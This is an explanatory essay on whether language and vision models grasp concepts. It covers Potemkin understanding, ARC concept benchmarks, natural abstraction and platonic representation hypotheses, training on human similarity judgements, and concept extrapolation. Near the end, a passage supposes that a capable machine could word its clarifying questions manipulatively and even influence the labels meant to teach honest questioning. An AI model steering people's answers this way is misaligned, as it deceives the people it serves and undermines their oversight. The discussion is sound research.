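Someone who can explain that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables can usually also pick one out from a page of poems, write one, and use the idea in a new task, such as repairing a haiku that has lost a word. Exams depend on this, because a teacher assumes that a student who answers a few questions well could answer many others. People often learn to apply everyday concepts before they can define them, as most do with fruit and vegetables. A language model has been trained on definitions of almost everything, so we may not learn much about what else it can do from seeing it state one.

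### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out the assumption behind exams formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives each possible definition or example x the value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f*. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. A student who thinks that haikus go 5-8-5, for instance, will get them all wrong in the same way. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S that exposes every such human mistake, so that for any person

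if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, and it could then answer every question in S correctly even though its interpretation, f, differs from the correct one, f*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then judged whether examples fit the concept, wrote its own examples under given constraints, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit.

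| Task | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is doubled so that random guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise the mistake.

To test whether the models were consistent, Mancoridis and colleagues had each one write an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge it in a separate query. Once the doubling is undone, the two answers conflicted 11 per cent of the time on average, with GPT-4o at 32 per cent and o3-mini, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), at under 2 per cent. But DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did worse at editing than its non-reasoning counterpart.

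A critical LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that nobody measured how often people fail these tasks. Both points seem right. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the first, because performance on further questions improved only modestly when they required several correct classifications as well as a definition. The post also halves all three failure rates to undo the doubling, but the paper describes doubling only for classification, so the 40 per cent figures probably shouldn't be halved.

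Some of the tasks also required more than knowing the concept. In one, models had to create a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse), sometimes without using any payoff twice. Many people who know the definition would make mistakes on that. In another, models had to judge whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and trained psychologists decided the correct answer by majority vote. Task difficulty is a less plausible explanation for GPT-4o's mistakes with rhymes.

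### From a description to a word

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found more encouraging results when they gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 a description of a thing and had it supply the word, like a dictionary in reverse. The prompt began with other descriptions paired with their words. The model gave the exact word 79.5 per cent of the time with one such example and 89.5 per cent of the time with 24.

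In some prompts, Xu and colleagues paired the description they were about to ask about with a meaningless label, such as a capital letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word instead, so it wasn't just copying from the prompt.

The concepts' embeddings, which the model computed from the descriptions, kept nearly the same relations to each other whichever examples came first in the prompt. The distances between concepts with one example correlated at 0.80 with the distances with 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 with 24 examples. The relations were also fairly human, correlating at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings for pairs of words, compared with 0.46 for an older set of fixed word embeddings. Across 67 open models, the more accurate ones had more similar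 structures.

In this experiment, "context" means a random selection of other dictionary entries. A concept should stay the same when irrelevant entries change, so the result is a good sign. But none of the prompts gave a purpose, so the experiment doesn't test whether the concepts would change if one did. Matching a description to a word is also close to stating a definition, so a model could do it perfectly and still fail to apply a concept, for example by writing a bad haiku.

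Learning a structure and using it may be separate abilities. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could work out from a prompt how a set of items was arranged, for example along a line, and then use that arrangement in another task. Open models struggled. Many of the leading reasoning models did much better, especially with lines, but still made mistakes.

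### From text to pictures

A concept learned from text should also apply to things a model sees. To test this, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, joined a small language model to DINOv2, the image model that learned from unlabelled pictures, and trained only the network connecting them. The training used questions of the form "Is there a koala in this image?" for 1,216 kinds of thing. In the strictest version, no picture came with a broad label such as "animal" or "bird".

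The combined models were still more accurate than chance at detecting whether a new picture contained an animal or a bird. The link between "koala" and "animal" must have come from the language model, because versions whose language model started with random values did little better than chance.

The models did more than apply a rule that anything called a crow is a bird. When the researchers labelled pictures of kayaks "crow" and pictures of hummus "cardinal", scores on the broad categories fell to chance. When they shuffled the names among birds, so that penguins were called crows, performance was almost the same as with the true names. They also swapped whole categories, so that pictures of vegetables carried the names of vehicles. On this smaller set of pictures, the models scored an F1 of 51.5, compared with 57.5 for the true names and 34.7 for always giving the more common answer. So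 a model could learn to classify vegetables as vehicles, provided the vegetables looked enough alike.

Models also did better on broad categories whose members look alike in the ordinary version of the test. How well the language model had learned the category from text made no detectable difference. Functional categories such as "seat" may therefore not carry over this way, because a barstool and a beanbag look so different. However, the main experiments used language models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the training data for most commercial systems includes pictures with broad labels.

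People also use categories to generalise new facts. A listener who hears that "bears" have a certain hormone will expect the next bear to have it, less confidently than after hearing "all bears" but more confidently than after "some bears". Even four-year-olds follow this order. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment with vision-language models, showing each a picture of the animal. They first checked whether ten models could identify the animals and understood "all" and "some". Only two passed convincingly, and both followed the human order. Even the model that was best at identifying animals answered all twenty questions about a kind correctly for only 66 per cent of kinds.

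Models also make errors of inference that are hard to imagine a person making. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that a model might rate "a person breathing" as plausible but "a dentist breathing" as implausible. This may be because writers seldom mention that dentists breathe. A method that made the model's answers consistent across broad and narrow categories also brought them closer to people's judgements.

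### Inside, above and the same

"Inside" and "same" are harder to learn from appearance than "bird", because a coin in a jar doesn't look much like a cow in a field. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues tried to test whether their models could learn "above" from examples of "below", but the models couldn't learn the basic task.

Researchers often test such concepts with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One correct answer doesn't show that the solver has a general concept such as counting, because another rule may happen to give the same answer. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) therefore tests each of 16 concepts with ten puzzles, each with three test grids.

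Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models for the rule as well as the answer. With the grids written as numbers and a programming tool available, OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent of the tasks, slightly more than the 73 per cent people solved from pictures. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 per cent for people.

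In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the colour's code number, and remove the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The seed rule and the dessert rule for fruit differ in the same way, but no person looking at coloured squares would think of sorting them by code number. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models received those numbers and the people didn't. Another 19 per cent of people's correct answers came with rules that nobody could classify. It seems unlikely that all of those rules were unintended, but if they were, people did about as badly as o3.

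When the models were given pictures instead, the problem was reversed. With the programming tool, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the test grids but produced the right grid for only 29 per cent. It had trouble reading the size of the grid, among other things, and this difficulty reading the images was probably part of the reason it could state a rule but not apply it.

Those models are now old, and the original puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues published 1,600 new puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale*, with a hundred puzzles for each concept and ten test grids per puzzle. They tested only models with downloadable weights. The table gives the percentage of test grids that the two best models got right for some of the concepts.

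| Concept | Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters) | Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 83 | 80 |
| Above and below | 73 | 75 |
| Inside and outside | 58 | 61 |
| Same and different | 36 | 44 |
| Order | 40 | 28 |
| Count | 33 | 28 |

The models were fairly good at locating things and much worse at comparing them. Scores for counting may be low partly because the solver had to show each count as coloured bars or stripes laid over the grid.

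Consistency was a bigger problem. Qwen3.5 solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. The researchers checked the puzzles by hand, so few are likely to be impossible. Three examples may be too few for some learners. A tiny network trained from scratch on these puzzles solved all ten grids in 2 per cent of them when given three examples of each, and in 58 per cent when given 24.

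Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen3.5 represents the puzzles internally. They measured how often two puzzles with the same label were closer together than two with different labels, which would happen half the time by chance. At the layer where the grouping was clearest, the figure was 73 per cent for the operation (such as recolouring or moving an object) and 64 per cent for the intended concept. This is another case of cross-classification, since a puzzle about recolouring whatever is inside a box belongs to both groups. The stronger grouping by operation isn't a mistake, but it differs from the grouping the puzzle's designers had in mind.

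### One rule, five tests

The closest thing to a repeat of the Potemkin study with newer models uses these puzzles too. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models. For each puzzle, the model had to

- write a program that carries out the rule
- say which of five new before-and-after pairs follow it
- make a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
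- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

On 400 well-known ARC puzzles, the three American models solved 84 to 89 per cent in the ordinary way. Each of the five models passed all five tests on between 21 and 58 per cent of these puzzles, and on between 1 and 8 per cent of 50 new ones. Writing the program was the hardest test on the new puzzles, partly because the program had to work on many grids, and the models succeeded 6 to 25 per cent of the time. A model had to work out the definition for itself in these puzzles, whereas it can recall the definition of a haiku.

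A solver that passes each test 80 per cent of the time, independently, will pass all five only 33 per cent of the time. To account for this, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had already passed all five tests. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2 per cent when given the same test five times. Without the test of making a new pair, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent. Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, which would show up in any test repeated often enough.

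They also report that models often give answers that contradict the correct programs they wrote. But each test took place in a fresh conversation, so the model didn't have its program available when it answered the other questions and may have worked out a different rule for them.

Near-misses were a clearer weakness. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47 per cent of the wrong answers that people had produced or designed, and the other models accepted 60 to 71 per cent. GPT-5.4 rejected nearly all the wrong answers generated automatically, for example by changing a colour. Models make similar mistakes with verbal definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) lists 69 subtly falsified definitions that every model tested accepted. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler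 model rejected. One such definition said that a standby component takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the main component, which a busy engineer might also miss.

The *PotARCin* results probably understate what current models can do, because the researchers mostly used low reasoning effort and stronger models have come out since. Also, nobody gave people all five tests. At least one team member had solved each new puzzle, but that shows only that the puzzles can be solved.

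The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls models' understanding in use "real but uneven", which fits these results. Models can usually identify a concept from its description, and even small ones can carry a broad category from text to pictures if its members look alike. Models are less reliable at rejecting near-misses, comparing or counting things, and applying a new rule consistently. A model that correctly explains why cooks treat tomatoes as vegetables will probably put them in the right place on a shopping list, but it would be worth checking several lists to see whether it does so every time.

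## Do models come to share human categories on their own, or must people supply them?

Language models and image models learn most of their categories without anyone giving them a list. One explanation is that the world comes in groups that any capable learner will find. If so, models should move closer to human categories as they improve, without anyone teaching them. The other explanation is that many human categories reflect human purposes, so models would have to get them from people, either indirectly through text and captions or from judgements that people make specifically for training.

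### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The first part of the hypothesis is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information relevant to things far away. To predict how hard a gas will push on a piston, an engineer needs to know the gas's temperature, volume and quantity, but not the position of every molecule. The second part is that many kinds of mind, including machines built differently from brains, will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people already use. If this is true, it should be much easier to build AI systems that understand what people mean.

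Wentworth and David Lorell later stated exact conditions in *Natural Latents* (2025), one of the works listed in Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, which estimates that one to ten people work on the subject full-time. Take two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, and a summary of them, Λ. The summary is natural if

- X₁ and X₂ tell us nothing more about each other once we know Λ, and
- either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

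Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two tomatoes from the same crate. Either one reveals the variety, and once we know the variety, one tomato tells us little more about the other. Now suppose another learner has a different summary, M, which meets the first condition. M must then contain Λ. Given M, the two tomatoes are unrelated, but each of them still determines Λ, and two unrelated things could not give the same answer every time unless M had already fixed it. So any learner that can explain why the tomatoes are alike has to represent the variety somehow. (Real cases meet the conditions only approximately.)

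These conditions don't favour botany over cooking. Cookery books and supermarket layouts both show which plants people treat as vegetables, and that list accounts for much of what they share. "Vegetable" is therefore a fairly natural summary too, if the learner's world contains cooks. A reader commenting on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* made the general point that if enough influential agents use a category, it becomes useful for predicting things far away, even if it was unnatural to begin with.

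Other readers were more sceptical. One pointed out that cultures and academic fields arrive at different abstractions even though human brains are much alike. This reader suggested separating the claim that some abstractions are useful from the stronger claim that only one set is natural. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress against a reference island that may be imaginary. Western anthropologists found it very hard to work out what the island was for, and the navigators found maps drawn from above just as hard to understand.

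The reply was that natural abstractions are discrete. People who never see snow may lack the concept, but two people who have it won't have slightly different versions, which would explain why a few examples are usually enough to teach a word. This argument works better for snow than for furniture, because McCloskey and Glucksberg's students presumably all had the concept of furniture and still disagreed about whether bookends counted. They may have shared the summary and differed only about borderline cases, but the tomato is a borderline case too.

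*Natural Abstractions*, a review of this research, treats the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions as separate from the mathematics Wentworth uses to describe those abstractions. The claim could be true even if the mathematics were wrong, and researchers can test it by comparing trained models.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made such comparisons in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and argued that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are coming to represent the world in the same way. They named the endpoint of this convergence after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

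Their measure compares neighbours. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, an image model finds the k most similar pictures, and a language model finds the k captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score is

score = average over all pictures of (neighbours in common / k).

With ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, random choices would score about 0.01. More capable language models agreed more with image models, but the highest score was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise. They also compared 78 image models with each other. The models that did well on many tasks represented pictures similarly, while the weaker ones varied more.

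"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models may come to represent the world in similar ways. The more tasks a model can do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And neural networks tend towards simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow.

Huh and colleagues also work out what the endpoint would be in an idealised world. There, a model that learns which events occur close together in time ends up with

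similarity(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose tomatoes appear in 1 per cent of scenes, onions in 2 per cent and both in 0.4 per cent. Chance would put them together in only 0.02 per cent, a twentieth of that, so their similarity is ln 20, or about 3, plus the constant. If tomatoes and acorns appear together only a fifth as often as chance would produce, theirs is −1.6 plus the constant.

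This learner groups the tomato with the onion, as a cook would, because tomatoes appear mostly in kitchens in its world. A learner trained on botany lectures would find tomatoes and acorns together more often. Both would have learned true facts about which things appear together. Someone must decide which scenes count and how often each occurs before the formula can give a single similarity for each pair.

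The derivation also assumes that every kind of observation preserves all the information about an event, so that pictures and text have the same statistics. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations don't. A photograph, for instance, can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech. They also think systems built for one narrow task might never converge with the rest.

### Shared neighbours, disputed distances

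Much of the later debate is about how to measure similarity between models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give two reasons larger models can look more alike than they are. Some similarity measures rise automatically when embeddings contain more numbers. Larger models also tend to have more layers, which creates more chances of a lucky match because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers.

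To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and recorded how high a score could get by chance. If a real score is s and the threshold from the shuffled data is τ, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.14. One measure uses all the distances on a model's map. After correction, its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

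Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that image and language models agree closely even on which items are nearest neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may be the only other car. With 15 million, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. For one such pair of models, the agreement score based on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 on the small collection to 0.008 on the large one. Two image models, by contrast, kept agreeing with each other as the collection grew. They conclude that pictures and text lead models to the same broad categories but to different arrangements within them.

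The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because the second test requires much finer agreement. The nearest ten of 1,024 pictures are the closest 1 per cent, whereas the nearest ten of 15 million are the closest 0.00007 per cent. When Koepke and colleagues compared the closest 1 per cent in both cases, the scores were stable. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make the same argument more generally in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They also found that the correction for lucky matches between layers can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and agreement into −0.85. When they compared a fixed layer from the middle or end of each model, the trend kept its direction. They therefore regard convergence of whole maps as an open question.

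*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that models share a structure of relations rather than distances. One of its measures is the shortest network of links that joins all the points on a map. Shi and colleagues checked this measure on pairs of image and language models and found that about 88 per cent of the shared links joined a point to its nearest neighbour, so it mostly repeats the earlier result about neighbours.

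According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence that models converge is already overwhelming, but researchers don't agree on what they are converging to. Models trained separately on pictures and on text do seem to agree broadly. Both tend to put fruit near other fruit, for example. But a tomato is at the edge of the category, where a small difference in how a model arranges concepts could change whether it is grouped with fruit.

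Models can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. Many learn from the same photographs and captions, all made by people, and Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations. It suggests studying what a representation does for a system in a task, which for a tomato would mean asking whether the system is cooking or classifying plants.

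Even if two systems organise concepts similarly, someone may have to show which concept in one corresponds to which in the other. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tried to match the internal features of different models. Methods that used only the overall shape of the data failed to match individual items in real models, but pairing as little as 1 per cent of the data fixed this. These matches were between models, but if people's concepts behave similarly, a modest number of human examples might do much to align a model's concepts with people's.

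### Classifications that cross one another

The philosopher John Dupré argues in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) that there is no single correct set of categories to converge on. He calls his view promiscuous realism. Things really do resemble each other in many ways, and people with different purposes pick out different resemblances, so many classifications can be sound even when they cut across each other. For example, botanists traditionally had good reasons to put onions and garlic in the lily family, and cooks have good reasons not to think of garlic as a lily.

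Dupré's view is compatible with the claim that some abstractions are useful to many minds, but not with the stronger claim that there is a single natural set of them. Studying chatbots can't settle whether such a set exists, because human text contains both the botanist's "fruit" and the cook's "vegetable", and all these theories imply that a model trained on that text will learn both.

A better test would use a system trained on observations of plants but on nothing people have written, cooked or arranged. Wentworth's hypothesis suggests that it would find something like the botanist's fruit, since having seeds goes with growing from a flower and attracting animals. It would be unlikely to form "vegetable", because it would never see people use celery and carrots in similar ways. The platonic hypothesis, at least in its idealised form, implies a single set of similarities, determined by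 which things occur together. Dupré would expect the groupings to depend on the system's task. A system that predicts how seeds spread might group the tomato with other juicy fruits that animals eat and separate it from the acorn, while one that predicts which parts of a plant rot first might ignore seeds altogether.

No existing system has learned categories entirely without human input. The closest is perhaps an image model such as DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled photographs, though people chose what to photograph. In Vera's experiment, simple learners that used DINOv2's embeddings had trouble only with words that group things that look very different. Models therefore seem able to learn many categories based on appearance from pictures alone, but few based on use.

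### Learning from people's disagreements

If a model's categories differ from people's, researchers can train it on human judgements. An ordinary label contains little information, because a clear photograph of a cat and a blurred one that might be a dog both get the label "cat". In 2019 Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected about fifty answers for each of 10,000 small photographs, in a dataset called CIFAR-10H. They then trained classifiers on the whole spread of answers, known as soft labels. The loss for one photograph is

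loss = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + …),

where p is the share of people who gave each answer and q is the classifier's probability for it. If 70 per cent of people say "cat" and 30 per cent say "dog", the loss is lowest when the classifier gives the same 70 and 30 per cent. With a single label, it would be lowest at 100 per cent for "cat". Classifiers trained on the human answers did better on new sets of pictures and were harder to fool with deliberately altered ones.

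Soft labels show how people divide over a list of names, but not how the named things relate to each other. To learn that, psychologists use the odd-one-out task. People see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two, which also identifies the pair they find most alike. The standard model of this choice starts from a similarity S for each pair, computed by multiplying the matching numbers in two embeddings and adding up the results. For things i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the chosen pair is

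P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

Suppose tomato and apple have a similarity of 2, tomato and carrot have a similarity of 1, and apple and carrot have a similarity of 0. The exponentials of these numbers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of choosing tomato and apple as the pair is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67, which leaves the carrot as the odd one out. The other two pairs have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.09.

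### A teacher and its students

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used this task to reorganise image models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They started with THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. Those objects form about a billion different trios, so people had judged fewer than one in 200 of them. The collection also had only one photograph of each object. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that a large model trained directly on so few pictures soon fits them too closely and loses much of what it had learned.

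The researchers got round this in four steps.

1. They estimated how people's choices would divide on each trio, using a statistical model fitted to the THINGS judgements. This gave them soft labels instead of single answers.
2. They built a teacher from SigLIP, a model trained on images and text. They left SigLIP itself unchanged and learned only a transformation of its embeddings, x′ = Wx + b, that made the odd-one-out probabilities match people's. A penalty discouraged W from rearranging things that were already close together.
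3. They used the teacher to sort about a million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. Then they drew ten million trios, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and had the teacher give probabilities for all of them.
4. They trained other image models, the students, to give the same probabilities, with another penalty for moving far from their original settings.

In the last step, the loss for a trio is the sum of p ln(p/q) over its three pairs, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the student assigns 1/3 to each pair, the loss is 0.27.

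The transformation in the second step raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44 to 62 per cent. The ceiling for any model is about 67 per cent, because people disagree with each other. The transformation multiplies an embedding by fixed weights, which can't add information about the picture. SigLIP must therefore have learned most of the relevant features already, and people's judgements mainly determined how much each one should count.

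### What the students gained

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested the student models on new judgements from 473 people, using different kinds of trios. The table gives the percentage of trios on which a model chose the same odd one out as most people did, where guessing would score 33%. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Kind of trio | Before | After | One person |
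|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Three things from one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

The largest gains were on broad categories, where an ordinary ImageNet classifier had done barely better than guessing. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people choose the starfish, but most image models chose the cat, apparently because of the background colour and texture. In one classifier, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits, and the training moved them towards other animals. The test counts the majority's choice as correct, and individuals often depart from it, so the students' scores above 62 don't mean that they understand animals better than people do.

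These models did badly on broad categories, even though Koepke and colleagues found that models share them. This is possible because nearest neighbours show only whether similar things lie close together. To choose between a lizard, a lamp and a lemon, a model has to compare long distances, and Gröger and colleagues found that models don't agree on those. The image models also differed a good deal in how they arranged things, and training on human judgements made them much more alike than they had become by themselves.

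The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. Before the training, it was hardly related to how long people took to decide on broad categories (correlations between −0.01 and 0.18). Afterwards, the correlations were about 0.5.

Training on human judgements also had practical benefits. When the models had to learn new categories from one labelled picture each, 32 of 40 results improved, and one model's score on pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for older classifiers, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. All the models also did better when the test pictures showed different subtypes from the training pictures. These models were fairly small, though, and Perception Encoder did very well on ImageNet-A without such judgements, so broad training can also make a model robust.

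Broad training didn't remove the gap on odd-one-out judgements. Two large vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better image models had done before their extra training, and clearly worse than the students. Both Gemini models are now old, and their successors may do better.

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) looked for what makes language models' answers match people's on such tasks. They gave 77 open models 35,000 trios each, drawn from the names of 128 THINGS objects, and compared the resulting maps with the human one. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training on how to respond to requests, were among the closest to people. Neither the number of parameters nor training on images mattered much. This counts against the idea that size alone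 makes models converge on human concepts. But instruction tuning also makes a model better at answering in the required form, so the untuned models' answers may understate how much they had learned.

### One map and several purposes

Training on human similarity judgements does not teach a model how context changes what a tomato is similar to. People in the THINGS study picked the odd one out from a set of objects without being told the purpose of the comparison. A model that learns their answers therefore gets one similarity for tomato and apple, and one for tomato and carrot, whatever the context. Muttenthaler and colleagues list their models' failure to account for context first among the limitations of their work, and add that similarity may also vary between individuals and cultures.

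An invented example shows the problem and a solution. Each food has two numbers, the first showing whether it has seeds inside and the second whether it is served with the main course. The tomato is (1, 1), the apple (1, 0) and the carrot (0, 1). When similarity is computed, each feature's contribution is multiplied by a weight that depends on the purpose. The table shows the probability that each pair is chosen as the most alike.

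| Weights (seeds, main course) | Tomato and apple | Tomato and carrot | Apple and carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purpose (1, 1) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Botanist (2, 0) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cook (0, 2) | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

With equal weights, the tomato is as close to the apple as to the carrot, which helps neither the botanist nor the cook. Soft labels have the same weakness, because they average the botanists' answers with the cooks'. Collecting more judgements would not fix this, because it would only make the average more precise.

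But the foods' embeddings are the same in all three rows. The objection therefore applies to using one fixed *similarity*. A single embedding can still serve several purposes if it contains the features each purpose needs. The extra training could have weakened features that matter only for unusual purposes. The improvements in learning from one picture suggest that the student models kept most of what they had learned, though eight of the 40 results didn't improve.

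*Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models* (2025) provides some evidence that people's similarity judgements call for different feature weights in different categories. The usual measure of similarity in a model uses the same features for every category. The researchers instead removed features from an image model, separately for each category, such as animals or food, until the model's distances matched human judgements as well as possible. The remaining features differed between categories. This is the same as giving each removed feature a weight of zero and every other feature a weight of one, with a separate set of weights for each category.

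That helps once a system knows it is comparing foods, but it doesn't help with the tomato, because the botanist and the cook are both comparing foods and still need different weights. The weights also have to depend on the purpose of the comparison.

Some recent models adapt their embeddings to the task. FocalLens, which Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues at Apple and elsewhere presented in 2025, takes an image and a written instruction and produces an embedding that suits the instruction. For a photograph of a person holding a bouquet, the instruction can focus the embedding on the clothes or on the flowers. Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding models, also from 2025, accept a description of the task along with a piece of text. Chatbots can do something similar without special design, because their embedding of "tomato" already depends on the words before it.

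Developers have mostly judged such models by whether they find the right picture or document, not by whether their similarity judgments change with purpose as people's do. The odd-one-out task could easily test this. Studdiford and colleagues asked their models which of two things was most similar to a third, and researchers could add "for someone planning a salad" or "for someone studying how plants reproduce" to the question. People would have to answer the same questions, because we can't assume that their answers would change much. When Hampton and colleagues told students what a classification was for, the students' answers about fruit and vegetables hardly changed. A model that completely regrouped foods whenever a purpose was mentioned might be very useful to a cook but group foods quite differently from the way a cook would.

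## How should a machine treat a case its training left undecided?

Suppose a household robot has learned the word "fruit" only from clear cases, which fit both the seed rule and the dessert rule. In an unfamiliar kitchen, someone asks it to put the fruit in a bowl, and there is a tomato on the counter. More training on people's general similarity judgements wouldn't show which rule this household uses. The robot could guess, leave the tomato where it is, or ask.

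### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at the company Aligned AI, worked on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to cases that its training examples leave undecided. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because the person also became permanently unresponsive and their brain began to decay. Now a patient whose heart has stopped may be walking about the next day, and a police robot using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Armstrong calls this model splintering. Features that used to occur together no longer do, so the word that covered them all loses its clear meaning.

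In a post called *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong proposes that a machine should first list the meanings that fit its labelled examples, then check whether they now call for different actions. Each candidate meaning r gives points to outcomes, and has a weight f(r) that is higher if r is simple and fits the examples well. Let m(r) be the most points the machine could expect if it pursued r alone. Then

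splintering = Σ f(r) × m(r) − m(Σ f(r) × r).

The first term is the total score the machine could get if it could pursue every candidate separately, and the second is the highest score it can get with a single course of action. Suppose the robot has to pick one food, and the seed rule and the dessert rule each have a weight of 0.5 and give one point for a food they count as a fruit. An apple satisfies both rules, so if there is one, both terms are 1 and the splintering is 0. If there is only a tomato and some rhubarb, the tomato satisfies only the seed rule and the rhubarb only the dessert rule. The first term is still 1, but the second is 0.5, so the splintering is 0.5. Splintering is therefore 0 when an ambiguity makes no difference to what the robot should do.

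When the figure passes some threshold, the machine can choose an action that is acceptable under all the likely meanings, or it can ask a person the question that best separates them. Asking becomes less reliable as machines become more capable, because they may be able to predict the answer each wording will get. "Shall I add the tomato, since it's a fruit?" and "Do you want tomato with your peaches?" would probably get different answers from the same cook. Armstrong suggests training the machine on examples of honest and manipulative questions, but expects that a powerful enough machine could influence those labels too. The machine would then have to rely on its own judgement.

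### Does a right extension exist?

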